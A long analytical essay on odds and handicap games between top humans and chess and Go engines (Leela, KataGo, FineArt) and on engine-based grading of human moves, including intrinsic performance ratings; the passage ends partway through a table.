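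Queen odds give a less reliable measurement, since nearly all the evidence comes from very fast games. In one-minute games against opponents rated over 3000 on Lichess's one-minute scale, the queen-odds bot won 338, drew 50 and lost 58. Nakamura drew a one-minute match with it. Ehlvest, who was ranked fifth in the world about 35 years earlier and was rated 2532 at age 63, lost to it 3–1 with three minutes a game. He blamed the loss mainly on moving faster than he needed to, as Kaufman recounts in Restrepo's discussion *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* (2025).

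### Classical games

Joel Benjamin's match against Leela was the first at knight odds with a classical time control. He was rated 2473 in January 2025, with a peak of 2620, and had an hour a game plus 30 seconds a move. Leela replied almost at once because the developers limited it to 20,000 positions a move. Benjamin won the first two games and the match, 4½–3½, according to Kaufman in Blass's discussion *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025).

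After the first day, the limit went up to 30,000 positions, about a second and a half of thinking, and Leela scored 3–2 in the remaining five games. Its score was even when it gave up the king's knight and worse when it gave up the queen's knight. Its performance rating over the eight games was about 2430.

The largest set of classical odds results comes from an event in Jerusalem on 29 November 2025, described in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*. Uri Blass, an Israeli chess enthusiast, organised and partly funded it. Nineteen players met at a chess club and played Leela on Lichess, with 90 minutes a game plus 30 seconds a move. They mostly used real boards and entered their moves online. Wins and draws earned prize money, and playing in one room made cheating hard. Leela moved at blitz speed and ran on two home computers, one of which played up to twelve games at once.

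Of the 38 games, 31 were at rook odds, with Leela playing White without its queen's rook. The 17 people who played them were rated between 1900 and 2463. The highest rated was the international master Yannay Ben Ari.

| Rook-odds games | Games | Leela won | Drawn | Leela lost | Leela's performance rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All opponents (average rating 2166) | 31 | 18 | 8 | 5 | 2321 |
| Titled opponents | 17 | 9 | 5 | 3 | 2417 |

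FIDE's lowest widely held master title, FIDE master, requires a rating of 2300, and 2400 is typical of international masters. Allowing for chance, the overall figure could be anywhere from about 2220 to 2460. The true strength is probably towards the top of that range, because 12 of the 17 players were between 12 and 23 years old, and the ratings of improving young players tend to lag behind their skill.

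Leela performed better against stronger players. The figures imply a rating of only about 2200 in the 14 games against untitled opponents. The developers attribute this to draws by repetition. The bot is set up for an opponent good enough to score half the points at the given odds, so when the opening goes badly, Leela allows an early draw by repeating moves. Weaker players take the draw, while stronger ones play on and often lose.

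The human players all started with an extra rook, and few of their losses came from simple oversights. Leela kept the positions complicated until the human missed something, sometimes because they were short of time. One serious error usually made the game close, and several small errors then decided it. Lichess gives each player an accuracy score out of 100, a measure related to average error, based on how much each move lowers the winning chances that Stockfish calculates. No human won with an accuracy below 97. Some lost with 90 to 92, and some drew with up to 94.

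Leela played seven games at other odds. It won both knight-odds games, one of them against the top-rated international master. At two-knight odds it won one game, drew three and lost one, for a performance rating of 1743. One of the draws was due to a computer crash, and three of the five games were against 12- and 13-year-olds. Kaufman used the whole event to estimate the rating at which a person would score 50 percent.

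| Odds | 90+30 | 45+30 | Fischer random, 90+30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 2600 | 2700 | 2700 |
| Rook | 2400 | 2500 | 2500 |
| Two knights | 2000 | – | – |

The estimate for the rook is based on 31 games, but the one for the knight is based on much less evidence. The Leela Chess Zero project treats the win over the international master as confirmation, but one game confirms very little. Benjamin's match had suggested a break-even rating of about 2430, though it was played before search contempt was introduced. Kaufman estimates that Carlsen would be about 200 points above the break-even rating and would score around 76 percent with an extra knight.

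### How much the clock matters

Leela thinks for only a second or two per move even in classical games, so comparing its blitz and classical results shows how much extra time helps people. In blitz at rook odds, it won 39 games, drew 11 and lost 9 against grandmasters in the world's top 50 with an average rating of 2714. Its performance rating was 2909, compared with 2321 in the classical games in Jerusalem. Kaufman concluded that the gap between blitz and classical play is about 600 points at rook odds, rather than the usual estimate of 500, and that odds seem to widen it.

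The extra 100 points may not be real. Leela performs better against stronger players, and the blitz opponents were on average about 550 points stronger than the Jerusalem field. Using only the titled players in Jerusalem, the gap is 2909 minus 2417, or about 490 points. Correcting for underrated teenagers would reduce the gap further.

Christopher Whittington, a chess programmer since 1980, objects to using fast games at all because he thinks blind errors are far too easy to make at such speeds. He says only games of 30 minutes or more would prove anything. Kaufman answered that titled players rarely agree to long games for modest prizes and that long games make undetected cheating easier. He accepts that the bots' performance would be several hundred points lower in long games. He also thinks a strong grandmaster with three minutes plays about as well as a 2200 player with half an hour.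 If he is right, blitz results against the world's best players show how the bots do against play of about master strength.

Whittington and Kaufman were arguing about a challenge that Kaufman ran in March 2026 and reported in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). Leela started without its queen, and its opponent without the queen's knight. Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to score more than half the points in 30 consecutive games. Leela scored over 86 percent in the first 300 games at 3+0 and similar speeds, mostly against international masters, so Kaufman allowed 3+1.

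Players of international-master and grandmaster strength then played more than 400 games at 3+1. Jeffery Xiong, an American grandmaster rated over 2700 in FIDE blitz, won the prize by scoring 20–14 overall, despite a losing record on his first day. Felix Xie, an international master, came second with 25–32. Nobody else who played at 3+1 came near an even score, including the grandmasters Hovhannes Gabuzyan and Keith Arkell. The bot's performance rating was about 2580 on FIDE's blitz scale, and over 100 points higher at the faster speeds. Wins against it took more than 70 moves on average, which is why one extra second per move helped so much.

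Whittington asked for examples of impressive wins, but Kaufman had not sorted the games. He said people lost partly because they were outplayed and partly because of tactical blunders, and that a loss at full queen odds usually requires a fairly obvious blunder. On 21 March 2026 he opened a second challenge at 3+0, with Leela starting without both knights. The prize was again $300 for the first player with a winning record and at least ten wins. Kaufman rated this handicap slightly larger than queen for knight, but expected that only a player of Xiong's class would win.

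### An amateur against Stockfish

Odds games against an ordinary engine give very different results. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal, who played at the equivalent of about 1100 FIDE, faced Stockfish 14 at its highest Lichess setting with various of the engine's pieces removed.

| Stockfish's handicap | Result for titotal | Rating titotal would need for that result in even games (titotal's estimate) |
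|---|---|---|
| Queen | Won about 90 percent of 10 games | about 3900 |
| Two bishops | Won 2, lost 2 | about 3549 |
| Rook | First draw after about 20 games, first win about 30 games later | about 2750 |
| Knight | Lost every game | – |

With an extra queen, titotal won by avoiding blunders and exchanging pieces. At the start, titotal had 39 points of material to Stockfish's 30. Exchanging all the bishops and knights would make that 27 to 18, raising the advantage from 30 percent to 50 percent. An extra rook helped much less, because a rook sits in the corner during the opening and Stockfish had time to win back material before the extra one came into play.

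The experiment was meant as an argument about artificial intelligence. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, had compared humanity facing a superior AI to an amateur facing a grandmaster, and said the amateur cannot expect to win. titotal replied that the amateur wins easily with an extra queen, so a large enough advantage in resources can beat a much more intelligent opponent. But titotal granted that real conflicts favour the more intelligent side more than chess does, because they involve secrets and new technology.

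Stockfish, however, was playing as if titotal would always find the best reply. When the Leela project first offered queen odds, it estimated that a player rated about 1800 on Lichess in rapid would break even against the bot. By March 2025, after search contempt was added, Kaufman put the break-even rating at 2550 in 5+3 blitz. titotal was rated 1200 on Lichess in blitz, 1,350 points below that level. By the formula, a player that far below would score about one point in 2,400 games. So the amount of material an amateur needs depends heavily on whether the engine was built to play from behind.

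Kaufman was surprised by the progress. He wrote that ten years earlier, people would have taken the idea of giving grandmasters a queen in blitz as a joke. He explained that "chess is more complicated than we thought it was". In March 2025, he also thought that perhaps the five best blitz players in the world would win a match at rook odds at 5+3. Nakamura lost at the slightly faster 3+2 three months later.

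### What a knight is worth

The obvious way to estimate a knight's value in rating points is to subtract the rating at which a human breaks even at knight odds from the engine's rating. Kaufman's comparison through Rybka put Stockfish at about 3550 on the human scale, and he thinks a 2600 player is level with Leela at knight odds. That makes the knight worth about 950 points, close to the 1,000 he estimated in 2008 for players of international-master strength receiving the odds. With the highest and lowest engine ratings estimated from the rating lists, 4000 and 3200, the value would be 1,400 or 600.

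These numbers are not evidence about the gap between people and engines, because the calculation starts from that gap. The engine in the calculation also isn't quite the right one. Nobody has measured how the odds version of Leela, thinking for a second or two on a home computer, would score from the normal starting position against people or Stockfish.

A second method uses only the odds results. Kaufman estimates that at the start of the game a knight is worth 3, a bishop 3.5, a rook 4 and a queen 8, on a scale where the pawn in front of the king's bishop counts as 1. Giving up a rook instead of a knight therefore removes one more pawn's worth of material, and it lowers the engine's rating in classical games by 200 more points. If every pawn's worth of material lowered the rating by 200 points, giving up a knight would lower it by 600, and Leela would be rated about 3200 without a handicap,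 400 above Carlsen.

Blitz results give a larger figure. Players in the top 50 scored 4 percent with an extra knight and 25 percent with an extra rook, a difference of about 360 points. At that rate the knight is worth nearly 1,100 points and Leela is rated about 3,700, roughly 870 above Carlsen. Both results fall within the range of 400 to 1,200 points consistent with the rating lists, but the method has its own problems. Kaufman derived the piece values from the same bots' games, and a pawn may not be worth the same number of rating points at every handicap. In his blitz estimates of March 2025, the pawn between knight and rook is worth 150 points, while each of the four between rook and queen is worth 125. If a pawn's value keeps rising as the handicap shrinks, extrapolating from rook and knight gives too low a value for the knight.

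The value also depends on who is playing. By Kaufman's rule of thumb, a player rated 1800 can give a knight to one rated 1400, a 1400 player to one rated 1100, and an 1100 player to one rated 900, so the same knight is worth 400, 300 or 200 points. Stockfish's missing rook was worth about 1,650 points to titotal by the blog's own conversion, while the same subtraction for Kaufman's classical estimates gives 1,150. An older table from the chess program Aquarium, quoted in Blass's discussion *What is the biggest odds that engines will be able to beat*, puts a knight at 800 and a rook at 1,250. Leela's results at knight odds improved by about 430 points between Navara's match and Liang's, without any comparable change in how well engines play ordinary chess, so a knight was worth that much less once the engine had learned to play without it.

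The handicaps are a more reliable measure of the gap than any conversion to Elo. With an extra knight, the best players lose heavily in three-minute games, and a strong grandmaster should be about level in classical games. Blass wrote in October 2025 that top players would still beat Leela at knight odds at 90+30, and he put the fair handicap between two pawns and a knight. If they scored only 50 percent, he expected them to learn from it and win the rematch. Xiong did improve after a losing first day, and Navara's preparation helped him win against the early bot. People have had little practice at this kind of chess. The networks trained on hundreds of thousands of odds games, while Nakamura played 30 in his two blitz matches.

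## Go matches in which the engine gives handicap stones

Handicap stones are an ordinary part of Go, so a person who takes them from an engine is playing a familiar kind of game, unlike a chess grandmaster who starts a knight ahead. Long before any engine could beat them, professionals used handicap stones to express how far they were from perfect play.

### How many stones against God

The usual question is how many handicap stones a top professional would need against God, who never makes a mistake. The best-known answer is attributed to Go Seigen, whom many consider the strongest player of the twentieth century. He reportedly said that the result would be uncertain with two stones, that he would be quite sure to win with three, and that he would bet his life on the game with four.

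A member of the forum Life in 19x19 gave this version from memory in the discussion *Code Name* (2026), citing no source and attributing it to Go only with an "I think". Another member recalled that some professionals before AlphaGo said they would always beat God with three stones, or possibly four. Without an original text, the wording and even the speaker are uncertain, but the handicaps recalled all fall between two and four stones.

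Nobody could test these guesses at the time, because engines still needed handicap stones to beat top professionals. Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* mentions that the programs Zen and Crazy Stone beat professionals of 9 dan, the highest rank, after receiving four or five stones. Those wins came in 2012 and 2013. The guesses also concerned all the room above human skill, which no match against an engine can fully measure.

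### What two stones are worth

By antti's reckoning, Black gains one komi by not paying it and two more for each extra move. If k is the fair komi, then

Black's lead with n stones and no komi = (2n − 1) × k

With a komi of 6.5 points, a handicap of two stones is worth 19.5 points, three stones 32.5, and four 45.5. When Shin Jinseo received two handicap stones from KataGo in July 2026, White received half a point, which reduced the handicap's value to 19 points.

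Published estimates of Shin's lead are close to this. Nate Morse, an American Go teacher and streamer, put it at 18 or 18.5 points in an interview with the game designer Frank Lantz a month after the match. A reviewer of Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), a video course on the match, got 19 from an engine. The figures differ partly because nobody knows the exact fair komi. A lead of 18.5 implies a fair komi of about 6.3. Further stones seem to be worth slightly more than the formula gives. KataGo's evaluations in antti's table rise by 14.4 points per stone between two stones and nine, and Morse also values a full stone at about 14.

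Against an opponent who makes no mistakes, Black wins a two-stone game if his own mistakes lose less than about 18.5 points in total. Black makes 110 of the moves in a 220-move game, so his losses must average less than about 0.17 points per move. Morse considers a one-point mistake almost severe at Shin's level, and he says people lose to engines mainly through many small mistakes, each losing a fraction of a point.

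At the start of Shin's third game, an engine estimated that Black had a 99 percent chance of winning, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026). By the rating formula, 99 percent corresponds to a gap of about 800 rating points. But an engine's estimate applies to a game between two players of its own strength. People lose points more often and less evenly, so a player with an 18.5-point lead wins less often in games between people.

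### Professionals who took two or three stones

In January 2018 FineArt, an engine from the Chinese company Tencent, gave Ke Jie two stones and won in 77 moves. It also played two-stone games on the Fox server against any professional who challenged it, with one minute per move. Morse puts its winning rate there at about 90 percent, slightly higher against average professionals and slightly lower against the very best. A 90 percent winning rate corresponds to a lead of about 380 points under the rating formula, on top of the two stones.

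Lee Sedol ended his career in December 2019 with three games against HanDol, an engine from the Korean company NHN. In the first, Lee received two handicap stones and gave HanDol 7.5 points of komi, which left him about 12 points ahead at the start. He won in 92 moves after HanDol made an elementary oversight. He lost the second game, which was played without a handicap, and the third, in which he again received two stones.

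Professionals also practised against KataGo. Yoonyoung Kim, a Korean professional, lost every game in a series she recorded, most of them at three stones. Choi Cheolhan, a former world champion, beat KataGo in an informal game with two stones. One member of the Life in 19x19 forum looked at KataGo's 2024 games with a professional named Nakane and concluded that a new engine's handicap matches should start at three or four stones.

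Most of these games were fast and low-stakes, and people post the ones they find interesting. The games suggest that an ordinary professional needed three stones or more against the best engines, which is already at the upper end of the handicap against God in the old sayings.

### Seven fast games in April 2026

*10 Years Since AlphaGo, Code Name* (Code Name: BlueSpot Operations, January 2026) announced a new Go engine that would play top professionals in public. The handicap would change from game to game until the two sides were level. The organisers promised an open test first, with several professionals from a disclosed ranking range.

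In a test on 14 April, an engine called GreenSpot played professionals who each had five minutes, followed by three periods of 30 seconds. *Code Name* gives the results.

| Handicap stones | Games | Won by the human side |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 (lost on time) |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 |

The human side won at four stones and then did worse at five, so the table mostly shows how noisy seven games are. The organisers did not name the players. Viewers who reviewed the two losses at five stones found elementary mistakes, and one doubted the quality of the professionals' play in general. A forum member wondered whether GreenSpot's developers had trained it to play objectively inferior moves that complicate the position, as the Leela volunteers did for chess odds. If so, GreenSpot could be the strongest engine at handicap Go without being the strongest in even games, but the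 test had too few games, played too fast, to settle this.

### Shin Jinseo against KataGo

Hankyung Media Group, publisher of the Korea Economic Daily, staged the July match in Seoul for the tenth anniversary of AlphaGo's games with Lee Sedol. The match's Korean title, Kisinjeon, roughly means "match with the god of Go". Lee Ha-young (2026), in *2점 깔고 도전합니다”... 신진서 9단이 ‘3억+제네시스’ 걸고 AI 카타고와 벌이는 세기의 대결*, reports that people proposed a game between Shin and AlphaGo in April, but Google opposed it.

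Shin chose a two-stone handicap, saying that beating an engine in an even game was now impossible, that three stones would probably favour him, and that two were worth trying. He had five hours per game plus one overtime period of 30 seconds per move. KataGo had to move within 20 seconds and could not calculate while Shin was thinking. It ran on four RTX 3090 graphics cards, according to DoNews' *申真谞受让两子击败KataGo，人机大战扳平比分*, an automatically written news brief. Shin received 50 million won per game and another 50 million per win, and two wins also earned him a car worth about 100 million won.

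On its second turn of the first game, KataGo approached a corner from a distance that professionals hardly ever see. Shin took this as a sign that the engine was set to play for his mistakes rather than for the best move. In Morse's account, Shin then played too defensively, and to make up for it he dived into the centre and started a fight that he lost. He resigned after 245 moves, Lee Bok-jin reported in *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽* (2026).

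Two days later Shin won by 4.5 points in a game of about 290 moves that lasted four hours and 50 minutes. He told reporters that his opening plan had worked, but that the pressure grew in the middle game and at one point he believed he was losing. On 21 July he won the third game by 11.5 points.

| Game | Moves | Result for Shin | Points lost from a lead of 18.5 | Average loss per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
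| 1 | 245 | Resigned | – | – |
| 2 | 290 | Won by 4.5 | 14 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 221 | Won by 11.5 | 7 | 0.06 |

The losses in the table are net figures, since KataGo may also have lost points. An engine that is behind may choose a risky move over the one that loses by the smallest margin, and a player who is ahead can give up a point to make the position safer.

Some coverage overstated the result. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* described Shin as the first person to defeat KataGo and left the stones out of its headline, but Choi had already beaten KataGo at the same handicap. Cheon (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, said only that Shin was the first to beat it in an official game. Shin told Kim Eun-young (2026), in *신진서 “AI를 이긴 것이 아니라… 격차를 줄였다는 확신*, that he did not think he had won and that people still find it hard to hold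 out in even games, but that he was now convinced the gap could shrink.

### How Shin kept his lead

Shin tried to reach the end of the game before KataGo could win back 18 points. A chess player with extra material exchanges pieces for the same reason, but Go players do not exchange stones, so Shin filled the board with settled positions.

In the second game he did this with the flying knife, a corner sequence (joseki) that Yangcheng Evening News's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) describes as a way to make the board as small as possible from the start. Its longest variations run to about 50 moves and settle around a quarter of the board. The result is roughly even, so a player who begins 18 points ahead keeps about the same lead with much less of the game left to play.

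KataGo, playing White, chose the complicated flying knife line. It has no database of joseki and no information about who its opponent is. A player who had to work out the line at the board would almost certainly make a mistake, and Morse believes this is why it looked attractive for White. Shin had memorised it, largely from KataGo's own analysis. Professionals still make mistakes in it against each other, so the plan carried some risk. Jeong (2026), in *알파고 이후 10년, 다시 만나는 인공지능과 인간 [세계바둑산책⑧]*, reports that Shin had prepared his strategy for more than a month.

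After the opening, Shin avoided fights where he could. In a fight, neither side's stones are yet safe, and one misjudgement can lose 20 points or more. According to Yangcheng Evening News, psychology is another reason. When an engine starts a fight or leaves a weak group undefended, its opponent can be nearly certain it has a good continuation, and knowing this affects how people play.

Morse believes that Shin read out sequences of moves at least as well as KataGo in all three games, and that KataGo wins fights by judging the resulting positions better. At the end of a sequence, Shin has to compare two completely different positions that both favor him, perhaps one by seven points and the other by nine. KataGo's network makes such comparisons far more accurately than any person can. Settling a corner or avoiding a fight removes some of these comparisons from the game.

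The third game went almost entirely to plan. KataGo opened differently, Shin answered with a solid corner move, and the two built territory without a major fight. Morse judges that Shin made no move anyone would call a mistake, and that he deliberately gave up much of the seven points he lost to get simpler positions. Shin told Kim Eun-young that he was sure of winning before move 100 because he did not expect the shape of the territories to change much. In the second game, KataGo attacked during the middle game, and Shin fought back and survived, which Morse says no one had done before.

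### Why the match was close

Chance is part of the answer. A 2–1 score is compatible with any true winning probability from about 9 to 99 percent. A player who won only one game in ten at two stones, as professionals did against FineArt, would still win at least two games in about one of every 36 three-game matches.

Shin is also an exceptional player, whom Morse regards as the strongest human in history and more dominant in Go than Carlsen is in chess. This probably doesn't explain the whole difference. After the handicap, FineArt's 90 percent corresponds to a lead of about 380 rating points for the engine, and Shin's 2–1 to a lead of 120 points for the human. That puts him 500 points above the professionals who played FineArt. On goratings.org he was only around 120 points above the second-best player, so other top professionals, who did hardly better than average against FineArt, should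 be much less than 500 points behind him. KataGo is also probably stronger than FineArt, which makes the discrepancy larger.

Thinking time could account for much of the rest. FineArt's opponents had a minute per move in casual games, while Shin had five hours, a large prize and a month of preparation. In chess, Kaufman estimated the difference between blitz and classical odds games at 500 to 600 points. Nobody has measured it for Go, but an effect of similar size would explain the discrepancy without luck.

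KataGo played under restrictions as well. The second game had about 145 moves for each side, so KataGo had at most 48 minutes of thinking time, against roughly four hours for Shin. Calculating during Shin's turns too would have given it about six times as long. The extra time might not have mattered much. One estimate put KataGo's search at more than 100,000 simulated continuations per move, far beyond the point where additional search changes most of its choices. But Morse reports that people who ran KataGo at home for longer sometimes preferred different moves in the second game.

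The missing handicap mode probably mattered more. KataGo trains partly on games in which one side gets many more playouts, or simulated continuations, than the other, and it learns to adjust its play. With handicap mode on, KataGo chooses moves as if its opponent searched much less than it does, including aggressive moves that a shallow search would answer wrongly. Without it, KataGo plays as if against an equal and does not choose worse moves in the hope of a mistake. Morse says that the organisers had turned some of these features down, and thinks that KataGo might have won the second game with them on.

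The first game complicates this account, because Morse initially took KataGo's strange early move as a sign that handicap mode was on. KataGo's search always has a little randomness, but he calls the move "astoundingly unlikely" without that mode. Whatever caused it, the move threw Shin off, and KataGo won only the game in which it played something strange. That fits Leela's improvement at knight odds after specialised training. Even KataGo's handicap mode is less specialised than Leela's training, since it comes from games against weaker copies of KataGo rather than imitations of people.

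The 1,500-point difference between AlphaGo Zero's rating and the best human rating of 2019 does not measure the gap between engines and people, so handicap results that contradict it are little evidence that engines are less far ahead than their ratings suggest. If the gap were that large, a person would win about one even game in 5,600, and a two-stone handicap would have to make up the whole difference.

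The match gives a rough estimate of the rating gap. If the 99 percent figure is right, two stones are worth about 800 rating points between players of KataGo's strength, and probably less when one player is human. With two stones, Shin was about level with KataGo or slightly ahead. His deficit in even games under the same conditions would then be 800 points or somewhat less, and he would win about one game in 100, which fits his own view that even games are out of reach. This gap is close to the middle of the range for chess, but it is based on only three games and on an engine's estimate of its own winning chances.

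An 18-point gap can be small relative to the board's 361 intersections and still have a large effect on results. Strong players reliably win from even small leads, so a player who loses a tenth of a point more per move than the opponent loses nearly every game. Shin's two wins show that the best human play can stay within two stones of a top engine for a whole game, at a slow time control and with the engine set to play ordinary moves, but they do not show that the gap in even games is small.

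These results conflict most clearly with the old sayings. If the best player alive is about level with a restricted KataGo at two stones, an opponent that made no mistakes and also played for human errors would probably need to give him more than two. Go Seigen's supposed certainty at three stones could still be right for Shin, but it looks too optimistic for the professionals who lost to FineArt and KataGo at two and three stones.

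### What another match could settle

According to Morse, the sponsors want to repeat the match every year with the best player at the time. Next year they may let KataGo calculate on the human's time and turn handicap mode on, still at two stones. If Shin then lost 3–0, it would be unclear which change was responsible. Changing only the thinking time would test whether the 20-second limit held KataGo back. If Shin still won about half his games, the limit would be a poor explanation for his success. Turning on only handicap mode would test how much a more human-specific style helps KataGo.

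Shin would start a three-stone match about 32 points ahead. He expects to be the favourite, so a win would mostly confirm what people already believe. A loss to KataGo in handicap mode would be much more informative, because it would mean that engines can gain a full stone against people by playing differently, without playing better in even games.

To find out how exceptional Shin is, the organisers would have to give other leading professionals the same five hours, serious prize and time to prepare. If they also broke even at two stones, FineArt's record would mainly reflect fast, casual play, but if they needed three, Shin's own ability would explain why he did better.

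Three games each would be too few for any of these experiments. An even score over twenty games would locate the break-even point to within about 160 rating points either way. Adjusting komi would also allow smaller steps than whole stones. Lee's terms against HanDol, two stones with a komi of 7.5, are worth about 12 points. Morse suggests a game with no stones and no komi, where the human would move first and start about 6.5 points ahead. If Shin could break even with KataGo at that handicap, the gap would be less than half of what the July match suggests.

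## Grading human moves against engines and solved positions

A professional chess player may play only 50 serious games in a year, which is a small sample for judging skill. But at about 30 important decisions per game, those games contain about 1,500 decisions. *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium* (Regan, 2012) gives this as a reason to grade moves instead of results.

### How the grading works

Researchers calculate a player's average error, the mean loss per move, by having an engine evaluate the position before and after each move. If White is ahead by 0.40 pawns before moving and 0.28 afterwards, the move lost 0.12 pawns. A move that matches the engine's first choice loses nothing.

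In *Understanding Distributions of Chess Performances*, Regan, Macieja and Haworth graded almost every major event in chess history this way, using the engine Rybka 3 at a reported search depth of 13 half-moves. They left out the first eight moves of each game, repeated positions, and positions in which one side already led by more than three pawns. Other researchers skip the first 15 moves because professionals often play them from memory.

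The result depends on how good the engine is, how deep it searches, and how the researchers treat positions where one side is far ahead.

### Ranking the world champions

The first well-known study of this kind, *Computers choose* (Guid and Bratko, 2006), compared fourteen world champions, from Wilhelm Steinitz to Kramnik, by using the engine Crafty to grade more than 37,000 positions from their championship matches. José Raúl Capablanca had the lowest average error overall. The lowest average error in a single match was Kramnik's 0.0903 pawns against Kasparov in 2000. When Kramnik played Veselin Topalov in 2006, his average error was 0.1220 and Topalov's was 0.1328.

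Capablanca avoided complications, which gave him fewer chances to go wrong. Guid and Bratko therefore measured how complex each position was and estimated how the champions would have done in equally complex ones. Kramnik came first by that estimate. Steinitz, who played in an era of wild attacking chess, had the worst blunder rate.

Many readers objected that Crafty, rated no higher than about 2620, was weaker than many of the players it graded. *Chess Performance Benchmarking* describes its ability to rank them as counterintuitive and in need of justification. In *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess*, Guid and Bratko responded by repeating the analysis at different depths and with stronger engines. Capablanca, Max Euwe and Steinitz ranked in the same order at every depth and with every engine. The rankings of players with similar scores were less stable.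 Crafty ranked Karpov ahead of Kasparov at all depths, while Rybka 3 ranked Kasparov ahead, and Bobby Fischer did much better when Rybka graded the moves.

The scores varied more than the rankings. Guid and Bratko had ten engine versions evaluate one position from a 1914 game between Emanuel Lasker and Capablanca, all searching 12 half-moves. The evaluations ran from +0.20 to −0.35, a spread of more than half a pawn, or about six times Kramnik's average error in his best match. Scores also change with depth, partly because engines give winning positions higher values as they search further, so Guid and Bratko recommend using the same depth for every position.

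A weak engine can rank players in roughly the right order without measuring how far they are from perfect play. It misses errors that it would make itself, and it can mark down a champion who finds a better move than its own.

### From errors to a rating

Regan, Macieja and Haworth found that the average error of players who were half a pawn ahead was almost double that of players in level positions. For players half a pawn behind, it was more than double. This is probably because people judge a loss in proportion to their existing advantage, as investors do with share prices, and not because strong masters play half as well as soon as they gain a small advantage.

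Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, corrected for this with a logarithm. If the best move is worth v and the move played is worth w, and both values are positive, then

scaled loss = ln(1 + v) − ln(1 + w)

A move that gives up 0.2 pawns counts as a loss of 0.18 if the player was 0.2 pawns ahead, 0.11 if one pawn ahead, and 0.05 if three pawns ahead.

They also changed what the engine had to evaluate. Guid and Bratko had compared the move played with the engine's favourite, but a choice among five nearly equal moves is different from a choice between one good move and four bad ones. Regan and Haworth therefore had Rybka evaluate up to 50 moves in every position, which took six to eight hours per game on one processor core. From these values, their model predicts how often a player of a given skill will choose each move:

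p = p₀^(1/y), where y = e^(−(δ/s)^c)

Here p₀ is the probability of choosing the best move, p is the probability of choosing another move, and δ is that move's scaled loss. The probabilities of all the moves must add up to one, which fixes p₀. The other two numbers, s and c, describe the player. A small s means the player notices small differences between moves, and a large c means the player rarely chooses a very bad one.

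For players rated 2700, s was about 0.078 and c about 0.502. For players rated 1600, they were 0.165 and 0.431. If there are only two reasonable moves and the worse one throws away a lead of about two thirds of a pawn, then by the formula the 2700 player chooses it 14 percent of the time and the 1600 player 24 percent. The model treats each decision as independent of the previous one, although real players often follow a plan for several moves.

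To connect skill with ratings, the researchers collected games in which both players were rated within about ten points of the same round number, such as 2500, and estimated s and c for each group. They calculated the average error a player with those values would make on one fixed set of positions from world championship games of 2005 to 2007. Using the same positions for everyone removes the advantage that quiet players had in the earlier study.

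| Rating of the players | Average error | Rating from the fitted line |
|---|---|---|
| 2700 | 0.0572 | 2689 |
| 2600 | 0.0624 | 2609 |
| 2500 | 0.0689 | 2509 |
| 2400 | 0.0749 | 2417 |
| 2300 | 0.0843 | 2272 |
| 2200 | 0.0883 | 2210 |

A straight line through these points gives the intrinsic performance rating (IPR):

IPR = 3571 − 15413 × average error

Regan and Haworth fitted a line relating players' ratings to their average error, in which every 100 rating points correspond to a difference of about 0.0065 in error. They used only players rated 2200 to 2700, so the line's rating of 3571 at zero error is an extrapolation. The engine that graded the moves, Rybka 3 at depth 13, may not have been much stronger than the best of these players. Regan and Haworth put it between 2650 and 2700, based on Kaufman's estimate of 2750 for a slightly deeper search.

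### A century of improvement

With this formula Regan could rate events from before the Elo system existed. The ranges in the table are his wider 95 percent intervals.

| Event | IPR | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| World championship match, 1886 | 2338 | 2154–2523 |
| St Petersburg tournament, 1896 | 2390 | 2323–2458 |
| New York tournament, 1927 | 2579 | 2518–2639 |
| World championship match, 1927 | 2770 | 2678–2861 |
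| AVRO tournament, 1938 | 2605 | 2547–2663 |
| World championship match, 1972 | 2646 | 2505–2787 |
| Strongest tournaments, 1996–2011 | 2742 | 2721–2762 |

The best players of the 2000s played about 400 points better than the contenders of 1886. The trend is uneven because the events are short. Kasparov's IPR was 2813 at Linares in 1993 and 2481 there a year later. But the long-run improvement is clear, and much of it came before engines could help players. In the late nineteenth century, after hundreds of years of chess literature, leading players were still far from the limits of human ability.

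The same method supports Regan's finding that a given rating has indicated about the same quality of play since the 1970s. Players rated 2600 had an IPR of 2647 in the late 1970s and 2611 in 2006–2009. The increase in players rated above 2700 therefore reflected better play.

### How small errors add up

A player rated 2700 makes an average error of about 0.057 pawns per move. Over a 40-move game, that adds up to about 2.3 pawns, not much less than a knight's value. An opponent who made no errors would usually win with that advantage, even if none of the 2700 player's moves looked bad.

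In *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, Barthelemy (2025) models how hard small errors are to see. The chance of choosing the better of two moves depends on how large the difference between them is relative to the smallest difference the player can notice, which he puts at roughly a tenth of a pawn for experts and a whole pawn for beginners. When two moves differ by 0.057 pawns, the expert in the model picks the better one about 64 percent of the time and the beginner about 51 percent.

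The same calculation works for two human players. Over 40 moves, a player rated 2700 loses only 0.2 pawns less than one rated 2600, yet should score 64 percent against them. Against a player rated 2200, the difference is about 1.2 pawns and the expected score is 95 percent.

The addition is only rough. The 0.057 is a logarithmically scaled loss, so the same figure means more real pawns when a player is ahead or behind. It is also the model's projected average for one set of positions, and an engine would lead the game into harder ones. Guid and Bratko warn against concluding from such scores that Crafty would win a pawn from Kasparov every eight moves. They explain that the scores depend on the engine and that only the comparison between players is reliable.

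Pawns are also a poor unit for measuring a player's winning chances, because a player who is four pawns ahead can lose one without consequences. Ismail (2022), in *Human and Machine Intelligence in n-Person Games with Partial Knowledge*, counted the loss in expected points instead. A move that reduces the player's expected score from 0.6 to 0.5 loses 0.1 points. Ismail applied this measure to 1.57 billion moves, mostly from ordinary games between people, and included all official world championship games since 1898.

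| Player | Games | Expected points lost per game |
|---|---|---|
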